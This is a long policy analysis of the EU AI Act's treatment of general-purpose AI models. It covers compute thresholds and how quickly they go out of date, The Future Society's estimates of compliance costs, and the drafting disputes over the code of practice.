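Google's main argument was that any compute threshold would miss some small but unsafe models. It accepted that larger models had so far tended to be more capable, but only when the architecture, training algorithm and data were the same. If a developer improves any of these, a model can do better with fewer operations. Google pointed to LLaMA and Mistral 7B, small models that performed surprisingly well, and to distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a larger one.

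Google also argued that two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in safety, for example if only one developer checks its data for bias and errors and keeps testing the model after release. This is true, but it is a poor objection to a compute threshold, which is meant to decide which developers must do this work, not to measure how safe their models are afterwards. Google compared its preferred method, evaluating outputs, to crash tests for cars, but regulators use cruder facts, such as weight and number of seats, to decide which vehicles need a crash test.

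Sorting models by their tested outputs has another problem. Such tests take account of a developer's safety measures, which Google counted as an advantage. But a company with good filters could then leave the strict class, and would no longer have a legal duty to keep the filters working. Google noted that some ways of releasing a model allow users to remove the filters. It also conceded that benchmarks were still immature and would need constant updating, and that capability is not the same as risk, so tested outputs were also only a proxy for it.

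The blueprint came out before the non-paper, but it already reflected Google's central point by treating compute as a temporary stand-in. In December, The Future Society defended compute as "a practical ex ante risk indicator", one that is available before anyone knows what the model can do or who will use it. Google agreed that the number of users, another possible indicator, lacks this advantage because a model has users only after release.

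The disagreement over outside testing was deeper. Google thought it disproportionate to require every provider to let external parties attack its models in search of weaknesses. There were no settled standards for how much access testers should get, what they should look for or how they should report it. Qualified testers were scarce, and one tester might see the secrets of several competitors. Google proposed that companies disclose their testing methods but not the results. The Future Society conceded that there was no mature market for outside evaluation, and that academics and non-profits did most of it. But a regulator learns little from the method alone, because two companies can follow the same procedure and find very different things.

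### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Kutterer expected in late 2023 that smaller models with better data would overtake larger ones, and that a FLOP threshold would "decay over time". Ho and colleagues have since estimated how fast. They write capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To measure k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family share the same training recipe. This is exactly the condition under which Google accepted that size and capability go together. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b then rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

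exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the time of the December 2023 deal would take less than 5 × 10^22 FLOP three years later, which is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose.

The uncertainty is very large, however. Estimates from the three model families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction a year, and the calculation assumes the same rate for small and large models, an assumption Ho and colleagues lacked the data to check. With a twofold reduction a year, well inside their range, the figure after three years would be 1.25 × 10^24.

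How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as companies train larger ones. The blueprint contains both ideas. It uses "cutting-edge", which describes a model relative to others, but it also argues that generality brings risk, and a model as general as GPT-4 does not become harmless because a better one exists. The Act leans towards the relative approach, defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition was already in the Council's text of November 2023.

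The two readings lead to opposite revisions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, and notes that Article 51(3) of the Act allows updates without prescribing a formula for them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares three thresholds as of that year. A threshold of 10^26 was above the frontier and would catch only models with new abilities that are hard to predict. At 10^25, around the frontier, some models might already be dangerous. A threshold of 10^24 was the most cautious choice but could burden developers unnecessarily. The paper recommends using compute mainly as a first filter to find models that need a closer look.

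Anthropic's recent disclosures support a low compute threshold. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) revealed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The largest may have used more, as one commenter pointed out under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Even so, the presidency's compute test of 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of that year's models from a leading developer.

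Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion about 10^26 as a regulatory threshold. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The EU chose the same figure in 2023. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether 10^25 is still low enough, because developers usually keep their training compute secret.

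### Compute that nobody counts

Computation can also make a model more capable after training. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can do more computation during use. These figures are illustrative, but the Act's threshold does have this gap, because it does not count computation during use. Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024, and that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

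Regulators also cannot easily check the reported compute figure. The Future Society valued compute partly because it is "readily available internally", but this means available to the provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify the figure, discover undisclosed training runs, or detect when a company has stayed below the threshold by using distillation or splitting up the training.

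### What could replace it

The most prominent new candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a basis for shared safety standards and published the company's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who thought perplexity much better than compute alone because it also reflects gains in efficiency.

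Kaplan called perplexity an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training and does not reflect the second, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

A common scale of benchmark results, like the one Ho and colleagues built, comes closer to what Google asked for in 2023. It too can be applied only once the model exists, and its results depend on which benchmarks it includes. Another option is a threshold based on market impact, which researchers at Stanford had proposed as part of a two-tier system, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024). This has the same weakness as user numbers, since the stricter duties begin only after a model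 is widely used.

None of these fully replaces compute as a test that a company can apply before training starts. The Centre for Future Generations called the Act's method imperfect but the best available, and that still seems right for this limited purpose. It makes more sense to use compute to choose which models to examine, then use evidence about each model to decide what happens next. The Act allows something close to this because, as Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, compute is only one of several routes into the strict class. Kutterer adds that the Commission can supplement the benchmarks and indicators as the technology changes. But these safeguards work only if the AI Office has the staff and information to find a dangerous model that meets no threshold.

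### How close the final Act came

The blueprint's three tiers and the Act's two are more alike than they sound. Two of The Future Society's tiers were for models, and the Act also has two classes of model. The third was for generative systems, which the Act covers outside its chapter on general-purpose AI models. As IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) explains, systems fall under the Act's ordinary rules for bans, high-risk uses and transparency. For example, providers of generative systems must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. The presidency's draft of November 2023 had put that duty on the makers of models.

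The Act also uses size as a stand-in for generality. According to RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, the Act's text suggests that a model is general enough to count as GPAI if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained at large scale.

Others also proposed these things. Kutterer traces the idea of regulating capable models by compute to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and cites a prominent paper of July 2023 that gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. Kutterer also compares the two classes to the Digital Services Act, the EU law that gives all online platforms some duties and very large ones more. On some points the Act is closer to Google's non-paper. It has no tier for general-purpose systems at scale, leaves the details to a code of practice, and does not require providers to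 have outsiders test their models. Stanford CRFM also found no provision for giving independent researchers access to the models.

The Centre for Future Generations has asked the Commission to prepare a third class, above the present two and with its own compute threshold, for future models that pose "severe systemic risks".

In November 2023, the presidency asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. The final Act partly exempts these models. Their providers do not have to supply the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content.

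| | The Future Society, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Two for models, one for generative systems | Two for models; generative systems fall under other parts of the Act |
| Threshold for the strict class | Generality, with compute as a stand-in; 10^24 FLOP in the December memo | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can also designate smaller models |
| Updating the threshold | Over time, until better measures exist | By Commission decision, with no set formula |
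| Duties | One list: all of it for Type-II, part for Type-I, least for generative systems | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary for all models; evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity for the strict class |
| Outside evaluation | Part of the Article 28b duties that the December memo works through | Not compulsory |
| Open source | Separate governance measures | Exempt from documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk |

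## Was it right that compliance would cost providers little?

The claim was probably right for the few companies training the largest models in 2023. Even if The Future Society badly underestimated the cost of compliance, that cost would have been small next to what OpenAI spent on GPT-4. The estimate is much less reliable for a smaller company with a model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which The Future Society wanted the strict duties to begin.

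### What the memo compared

The Future Society wrote its December 2023 memo for negotiators preparing for the last trilogue, who had heard much about the burden of regulating models but had few figures. It estimated the cost of complying with Parliament's Article 28b, the strictest text under negotiation, so that the estimate could serve as an upper limit on the cost of whatever they agreed. It then compared that cost with the investment needed to build a model of a given size. The compliance costs in euros below are the sums of the memo's separate items.

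| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Compliance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €60.7 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234.5 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) | €456.5 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,992.5 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The largest model requires 33 times the investment of the smallest, but less than twice the compliance cost. Most of that cost is staff time, which increases only somewhat with model size.

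The figures come from public data, such as the research group Epoch's trend database and OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, and from interviews with experts at leading AI companies and outside evaluators. The Future Society also looked at what certification costs in other regulated industries. It called its sums "back-of-the-envelope calculations" and the memo a working document.

### The 10^24 case, step by step

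The first item is internal evaluation, which The Future Society assumed would take five extra full-time staff three months. Three would be operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year each, and two would be specialists in attacking models on €424,906 each, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job advertisement. Together they would cost about €362,500. The work takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in compute.

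External evaluation has more parts:

(€27,600 + €34,400 + €30,000) × 1.10 ≈ €101,200

The €27,600 pays for ten days of an outside expert's time at $3,000 a day. The €34,400 is a month's pay for the one and a half employees who help the evaluators. The €30,000 is a flat fee for everything else the evaluator does. The Future Society chose it after looking at certification costs that ranged from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products. The multiplier of 1.10 reflects a 10% chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation. Without rounding, the result is the memo's figure of €101,162.

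A model trained with 10^26 FLOP takes three months to evaluate and has a 90% chance of failing its first evaluation, which brings the cost to about €410,000.

The last item, €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system, comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. For an ordinary high-risk AI system, the Commission estimated up to €30,000 for documentation and about €330,000 for quality management. A general-purpose model is harder to document, but Article 28b was less demanding than the high-risk rules, and The Future Society assumed that these two differences cancel out.

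The full calculation for 10^24 FLOP is then:

€362,500 + €101,162 + €360,000 = €823,662

€823,662 / (€60,683,754 + €823,662) = 1.34%

Several of these choices push the estimate up. San Francisco salaries are two to three times as high as European ones. The memo adds five employees to the testing teams that the companies already had. It also counts the cost of a new quality management system for every model, although a company could presumably reuse one. Ten days of expert time seems short for an outside evaluation of a model with so many possible uses, but even with a hundred days, the share would be only 1.8%.

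### What counts as the cost of a model

The investment figure matters more, and the choices behind it mostly make compliance look cheaper. For GPT-4, The Future Society counted 25,000 chips at $12,500 each, or €289.3 million. It added €124 million for other hardware, €41.4 million for a year's labour and €1.9 million for energy. For the other models, it scaled hardware and energy in proportion to training compute but kept labour at €41.4 million regardless of the model's size.

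The memo thus counts the full price of the chips as a cost of a single model, although OpenAI could reuse them. The training run alone cost far less, about $41 million by Epoch's estimate, as quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

The Future Society defended counting the cost of buying chips by arguing that capital is the real obstacle, since a company has to find the money for chips before it can train anything. It added that cloud providers often lacked clusters big enough for the most advanced models, and that leading developers tended to buy their own chips. The memo also leaves out any lasting value of compliance, such as a better reputation with business customers, so it treats compliance and chips the same way.

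These arguments are reasonable for GPT-4 but less convincing for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which by the memo's scaling needs only about 1,160 chips. A cluster of that size is much easier to rent than one of 25,000.

The labour figure has a similar problem. It is half of OpenAI's 2022 spending on staff, which assumes that half its employees worked on GPT-4. This is cautious for GPT-4, because a lower labour cost makes the total investment smaller and compliance a larger share of it. But the same €41.4 million is 68% of the total investment for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a start-up would not spend that much on staff.

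The next table changes these assumptions. The rows for rented chips use Epoch's figure of $41 million for GPT-4, converted at the memo's implied exchange rate. For the smaller model, that figure is scaled down in proportion to compute.

| Assumption | Share at 10^24 FLOP | Share for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the memo | 1.34% | 0.22% |
| Half the labour cost | 2.0% | 0.24% |
| No labour cost | 4.1% | 0.25% |
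| Rented chips, labour as in the memo | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Rented chips, no labour cost | 31% | 2.7% |
| Compliance ten times as expensive | 12% | 2.2% |

No company trains a model without staff, so the rows with no labour cost are extreme cases. A more realistic case is a start-up that rents its chips and spends €10 million on salaries. Compliance would use about 6.5% of its budget for a model of 10^24 FLOP, nearly five times the memo's figure. For GPT-4, none of these changes brings the share above 3%.

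The same holds at the top of the range. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training at 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million, while the memo puts it at almost €2 billion. With the lower figure, compliance would come to about 1.5% of the training cost instead of 0.07%, but a developer with $100 million to spend on one training run can probably afford that.

The two outside estimates also suggest that training is getting cheaper, from roughly $2 million per 10^24 FLOP for GPT-4 to $1 million in the later estimate. Salaries for lawyers and testers do not fall with the price of computing, so under a threshold fixed at 10^24 FLOP, compliance costs would grow relative to training costs. At $1 million, a training run at the threshold would cost little more than the memo's compliance figure of €823,662.

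The memo's GPT-4 figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its table gives €124 million for other hardware, but a note in the appendix gives €111.1 million. The Future Society estimated the chip cost in two ways, from the number of chips and from OpenAI's reported spending, and the €111.1 million fits the second, lower estimate. Using €111.1 million in the table would raise the share for GPT-4 from 0.22% to 0.23%.

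### Duties and delays without a price

The memo does not estimate the cost of several duties in Article 28b, including data governance, energy logging, registration, safeguards against illegal output and the summary of copyrighted training material. The Future Society wanted to count only new costs, which excluded anything companies already did, and pointed out that efficient hardware saves money.

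Leaving out registration makes little difference to the cost. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that entering a high-risk AI system in the EU database takes at most two and a half hours and costs about €100. Data governance could be much more expensive, because a provider would have to check the sources of an enormous body of text for suitability and bias. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this work the large developers were already doing in 2023.

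The memo also underestimates the cost of a failed evaluation. It assumes that the provider pays for a second evaluation, which the model always passes, but nothing for repairing the model in between. This is a strange assumption for models at 10^26 FLOP, because The Future Society expected nine out of ten of them to fail the first time.

The memo's estimate also leaves out the cost of delay. Suppose a company needs to earn 10% a year on its investment and cannot release its model until an evaluation is over. For a 10^26 model, which the memo assumes takes an investment of nearly €2 billion, a three-month wait would cost about €50 million, or 35 times the entire compliance estimate. For a 10^24 model, a one-month wait would cost about €0.5 million and raise compliance costs from 1.34% to 2.1% of the investment. Companies can do some of this testing while they prepare a product for launch,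 so the real cost may be lower, but delay could still easily be the largest cost.

The cost of legal uncertainty is harder to estimate. The European Commission used a survey of companies in its AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for early preparation, to estimate that a lack of technical standards would raise compliance and verification costs for high-risk systems by 34% on average. The same increase would raise the memo's 10^24 figure to 1.8%. But survey answers about compliance budgets probably don't include the effects of customers delaying purchases or companies deciding not to launch products.

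### From the estimate to a threshold

The Future Society relied on rough numbers, but it recommended stricter binding duties from 10^24 FLOP "with great confidence" that they would neither hinder innovation nor weaken the Brussels effect, the tendency of companies to apply EU rules worldwide.

The estimate does not justify that much confidence at 10^24 FLOP, where it is most sensitive to its assumptions. The memo is persuasive for the six companies that had models above this level in 2023, which were mostly large or well funded. But the threshold would also apply to companies that reached it later, and for a European start-up the relevant figure may have been 6% or more.

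Hacker (2023), a law professor, applied the estimate to such companies in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*. The statement reported compliance costs of roughly 1% of total development costs for models of 10^24 FLOP, and called this a sum that everyone, "including Mistral, Aleph Alpha etc.", could and should invest. The memo does not quite support this, because its 1.34% is a share of an investment that includes purchased chips and half of OpenAI's payroll, and neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha had OpenAI's budget.

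Hacker's other argument for strict rules depends less on the exact percentage. If a provider doesn't fix a fault in its model, every company that builds on the model has to deal with it separately, so one provider's €800,000 may be small compared with what hundreds of customers would otherwise spend. The memo's case would have been considerably stronger with an estimate of those savings.

At the negotiators' threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the share is 0.42% by the memo's own figures. On cost alone, this was the safer threshold, because it spared the developers for whom the estimate was most doubtful. Hacker objected to it on safety grounds and wanted the Commission to lower it to 10^24 through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, so that the strict duties would also cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard.

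### What others estimated in 2023

Opponents of the rules for models objected to their cost but rarely estimated it. In June 2023, company executives warned in an open letter of "disproportionate compliance costs" for firms that develop or use foundation models, as Fortune (2023) reported. The same month, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) published the results of its trial of the Act with companies. It found that the full cost of compliance "cannot be accurately determined at this stage", and that many firms would need more than 12 months to comply after the technical standards were ready.

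Industry representatives put a figure on the cost in November, when 33 of them warned in DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) that a firm with 50 employees could pay "well over €300,000" to bring one AI product to market. The figure covered AI products, not the models underneath them. It came from the study behind the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, and The Future Society took its own figure of €330,000 for quality management from that assessment. The two sides therefore mostly agreed on what a compliance system costs, but disagreed on whether to compare that cost with the budget of a 50-person firm or that of a company spending at least €60 million on a model.

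DIGITALEUROPE has since estimated that a firm of about that size would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. This estimate is also for AI products, but it points to another gap in the memo, which includes no yearly costs once a model is on the market.

Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that published its own compromise text on 1 December, came closest to offering a second opinion on the cost for models. It went through 16 items that a provider would have to disclose about a model and judged the extra cost "minimal" for 13, including compute, model size and evaluations. It expected "some cost" for the data sources, the data summary, and the account of risks and what the provider had done about them. The researchers left out lawyers' pay, which they acknowledged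 could matter in practice.

The researchers wrote that they could not "confidently price" compliance with the stricter tier, which in their text included outside audits and cybersecurity, but they expected the cost to be marginal next to that of building and running such models. This supports The Future Society's view that compliance would cost the largest developers little, though the researchers were more candid about how little anyone knew. They also asked companies that complained about the burden to name the specific items they found expensive. Mistral, one of the most vocal critics at the time, would have been well placed to answer.

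### Evidence since the rules began to apply

Three years after the memo, there is still no good public figure for what the Act costs a GPAI provider, partly because of timing. The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, so a provider's spending in that time may not show what it will need to spend once officials can demand information and impose fines.

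The official estimates do not show how much compliance costs providers of general-purpose AI. When the European Commission proposed to simplify the Act in November 2025, it calculated savings on high-risk systems, staff training and registration. It acknowledged that it had found no reliable evidence of compliance costs for its other proposed changes. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code of practice contains no cost estimate either, only a remark that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

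The EU's code of practice requires more work than The Future Society priced in its 2023 memo. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), providers of models above 10^25 FLOP must work out how each systemic risk could lead to harm and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. They must also decide which kinds of attacker their security has to withstand, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days. Strong protection against model theft could alone cost far more than the memo's entire estimate.

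How much compliance adds to companies' costs depends on what they were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares each safety and security measure in the code's third draft with the published policies of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The overlap is far from complete. AI Frontiers found in July 2025 that no company's safety framework fully covered all four risks named in the code, and that companies often did not work out how a risk could turn into harm.

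Some costs fall on companies that the memo did not consider. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with businesses and civil society groups. Most of the complaints were about high-risk systems, particularly duplicate paperwork, but some concerned general-purpose models. A company that retrains someone else's model heavily enough can become responsible for duties that only the original developer can fulfil, such as a copyright policy for the training data. BMW asked who would then take on those duties. A small legal technology firm did not know when an adapted model counts as a new one, with new deadlines. The interviewees gave no figures for these costs.

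The many smaller developers who share models on the platform Hugging Face show little visible sign of compliance work. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found that explicit references to the Act remained rare there. Most concerned who was responsible, with little on how anyone had complied. Some developers stated that the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose.

The most concrete evidence comes from Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Luxembourg news outlet Paperjam that the company has a five-person compliance team, which also handles data protection and copyright law. At the San Francisco salaries in the memo, five people would cost about €1.4 million a year, and in Europe perhaps half that or less. This cost is in the same range as The Future Society's estimate, but it excludes engineers who test models and any outside lawyers.

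Mensch had already called the regulation "workable" in March 2025 and said it was not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). His company had campaigned against the rules, so this is fairly good evidence that they are affordable, though the final Act is lighter than Article 28b, the version whose cost The Future Society estimated. Mensch told Paperjam that the cost was manageable for a company worth €12 billion, but much less so for European start-ups, whose fixed costs rise faster.

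## What did it want from the code of practice?

The Future Society wanted a code that kept the AI Act's demands on the largest providers intact, even if some refused to sign it. The Act requires these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not say how. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from the European technology think tank interface, explains that legislators kept the wording broad so that it would not go out of date. Europe's standards bodies would normally write the details, but that takes years and the requirements were due to apply in August 2025, so the code was meant to provide guidance until the standards were ready.

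### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, and a public consultation drew 427 responses. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September, which was held online, as were almost all later proceedings.

The AI Office picked 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs and did not pay them. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and a majority worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and Montréal. They divided the subject among four working groups:

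1. transparency and copyright, for all providers of GPAI models;
2. how to identify and assess systemic risks;
3. technical measures to reduce those risks;
4. risk management and governance inside the company.

The last three groups dealt only with the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Their work went into a single chapter on safety and security. According to AI Frontiers, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired its drafting, with six vice-chairs.

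The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and revised the text after each round of written comments and meetings with participants. The code grew from 36 pages in the first draft to 66 in the second. The third draft reorganised it into two commitments for all providers and 16 more for those with systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Participants had until 30 March to comment on that version. In February, Euronews had reported a delay of at least a month because the experts needed more time to work in industry's feedback. The final code came out on 10 July, ten weeks late.

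Nobody voted on the code, and the chairs did not need a consensus, unlike the committees that write European technical standards. A thousand participants could comment, but none could block a sentence. The chairs also signed a confidentiality declaration that runs until July 2030, which makes it hard to trace a change to the person who asked for it.

Providers could also attend dedicated workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, because they were, in the European Commission's words, the code's "main addressees". Everyone else met the chairs mainly in plenary sessions where only a few people could speak, although the chairs were free to accept other invitations. The Act partly supports this unequal treatment. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". There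 is also a practical reason, since only providers would have to carry out the measures. But the arrangement gave the companies with the most to gain from a lighter text more contact with the chairs than anyone else had.

### An opinion article and five recommendations

The Future Society's written comments to the chairs are hard to find, and so is any record of which working groups it joined. Its known interventions are an opinion article, a set of recommendations, a joint letter and a second article.

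The Future Society's November 2024 newsletter announced the first opinion article, which was about the code of practice. The first draft of the code came out the same month. The announcement doesn't include the article's argument.

After the third draft, The Future Society published *Closing the Gap*, with five recommendations for improving the code. The public summary describes them as the result of a "preliminary analysis" but does not name the five areas they cover, so it can't be used to judge how far the final code met each one. It does indicate that the organisation was mainly interested in models with systemic risk, since it presents the code as a help to their providers and leaves out the transparency and copyright rules for everyone else. This fits the organisation's position in 2023, when it wanted the full list of duties to apply only to the most capable models.

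The joint letter and the second article are much more specific, and most of what follows about The Future Society's demands comes from them.

### The letter on fundamental rights and child safety

The third draft sorted systemic risks into two lists. Providers had to assess the risks on the first list, which included large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. They could decide whether to assess those on the second list, which were for "potential consideration" and included child sexual abuse material, intimate images made or shared without consent, and risks to fundamental rights.

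Sixteen organisations and individuals objected in a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology. The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, published the letter as *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). Toni Lorente signed for The Future Society, and the other signatories included CDT, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights.

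The signatories thought the optional list would weaken several other parts of the code. Outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had selected. A provider could tell a company building on its model that it had no information to share about a risk, because it had never looked for that risk. Responsibility would shift back to the makers of finished products. And if standards bodies later used the code as a starting point, their standards would have the same gap.

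The signatories also answered three arguments for the draft. The chairs had wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. But according to the letter, only one of the frameworks the chairs cited made a serious attempt to address human rights and child abuse material, and Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. The signatories had a point, because existing practice is a poor guide to duties that companies have so far ignored, though it is a sensible place to start where they are already doing the work.

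Another argument was that such risks arise when someone turns a model into a product. According to *EU's general purpose AI code*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters reasoned that a developer often cannot know how others will use a general-purpose model. They also thought these harms were better handled under the Act's rules for AI systems, EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act. The letter's signatories replied that training and fine-tuning affect these risks too. In its own longer analysis, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT argued that the existing laws do not cover rights risks that emerge from the model itself. It cited research on a dialect spoken in the United States, which found that larger models understood the dialect better but were no less prejudiced against its speakers.

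### Two readings of "systemic risk"

The third argument was legal. Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The drafters relied on the first condition, reasoning that if a less capable model can discriminate just as badly as a more capable one, discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities and falls outside the definition.

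Eight of the people who had negotiated the Act rejected this reading on 25 March. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, told the Commission that voluntary assessment of these risks "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". The signatories came from four political groups in Parliament and from the Spanish presidency, so they represented both sides of the 2023 negotiations. They argued that the chairs had confused the question of which models belong in the strict class with the question of which risks their providers must assess. High-impact capability is one test for putting a model in the class, but the provider of any model in it has to assess every systemic risk the model may pose. They added that the Commission can also put a model in the class because of its reach, and that it would make little sense to assess such a model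 only for dangers that come from unusual ability.

The negotiators warned that some risks could go unassessed, such as a leading provider adopting extreme political positions, making foreign interference in elections easier or restricting access to information. They also objected on constitutional grounds, arguing that essential rules belong in legislation and that a voluntary code cannot narrow what Parliament and Council have agreed.

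The definition supports their position less than their letter suggests. They quoted the part that lists fundamental rights but left out the opening words on high-impact capabilities, which are the drafters' best evidence. Still, the definition does name fundamental rights, and a reading that makes them optional for every provider gives those words very little effect. The drafters' test would also be hard to apply evenly, because small models can write phishing messages and propaganda, yet cyberattacks and manipulation were on the compulsory list.

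### Where The Future Society and the rights groups differed

The joint letter asked the chairs to add risks to the compulsory list and did not ask them to remove any, so groups mainly worried about loss of control could sign it alongside groups mainly worried about discrimination. Not everyone wanted a longer list. A comment on Hugging Face, written from the perspective of that open-model platform, complained that the third draft enshrined two of "the most problematic categories" of systemic risk while reducing transparency, to the disadvantage of smaller organisations.

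The Future Society and the rights groups differed mostly in emphasis. CDT devoted a whole analysis to fundamental rights. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), co-written by Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, made the same case in the press. The Future Society's June article is about who gets to decide what the code requires. It mentions the rights of European citizens only in general terms and does not specifically discuss discrimination, children or intimate images.

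Groups concerned with severe risks cared especially about outside testing. The second draft used a decision tree to show when a provider needed external assessors before release. *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, by the American think tank CSIS, found that providers would need them only in residual cases. Companies had feared that outside assessment would amount to approval in advance, and the draft stated that it did not. Industry representatives considered compulsory assessment burdensome, unfeasible and beyond the scope of the Act. Organisations focused on long-term risks still wanted it, and CSIS counted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among those who agreed.

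Small providers might gain from compulsory testing too. interface pointed out that a large company can hire its own cybersecurity experts and social scientists, while a small one has to buy that expertise. If the code created steady demand for outside evaluators, there would be more of them and they would charge less. In 2023 The Future Society had conceded that no mature market for such evaluations existed. On interface's argument, that is a reason to require testing, since a market is unlikely to mature while its main customers can do without it. But the market may take years to develop, which doesn't help companies that need an evaluator sooner.

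There is no clear public record of The Future Society's own position on compulsory testing in 2025. The letter it signed assumed there would be some outside assessment and criticized the planned scope as too narrow.

### The June 2025 article

By the summer, the dispute had moved from the code's text to how the Commission was finishing it. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director responsible for fundamental rights, had retired from the Commission that year. Amin Oueslati was a senior associate at The Future Society with a background in auditing and model evaluation.

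They alleged that these companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text, and were using both to push for a weaker code. They did not name the companies. If the allegation is correct, it is more serious than the complaint about provider workshops, which the Commission had announced openly. The March draft was the last one on which everybody could comment. During the four months before the final version, most of the thousand participants could not know what the chairs were changing or at whose request.

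Nemitz and Oueslati also thought that some people in the EU had made the signatures of big technology companies "the currency of the Code's success". A company can then demand changes by threatening not to sign. They gave the example of Meta, which announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. They thought companies refused in the hope of pleasing the US government, which had become increasingly hostile to EU digital rules.

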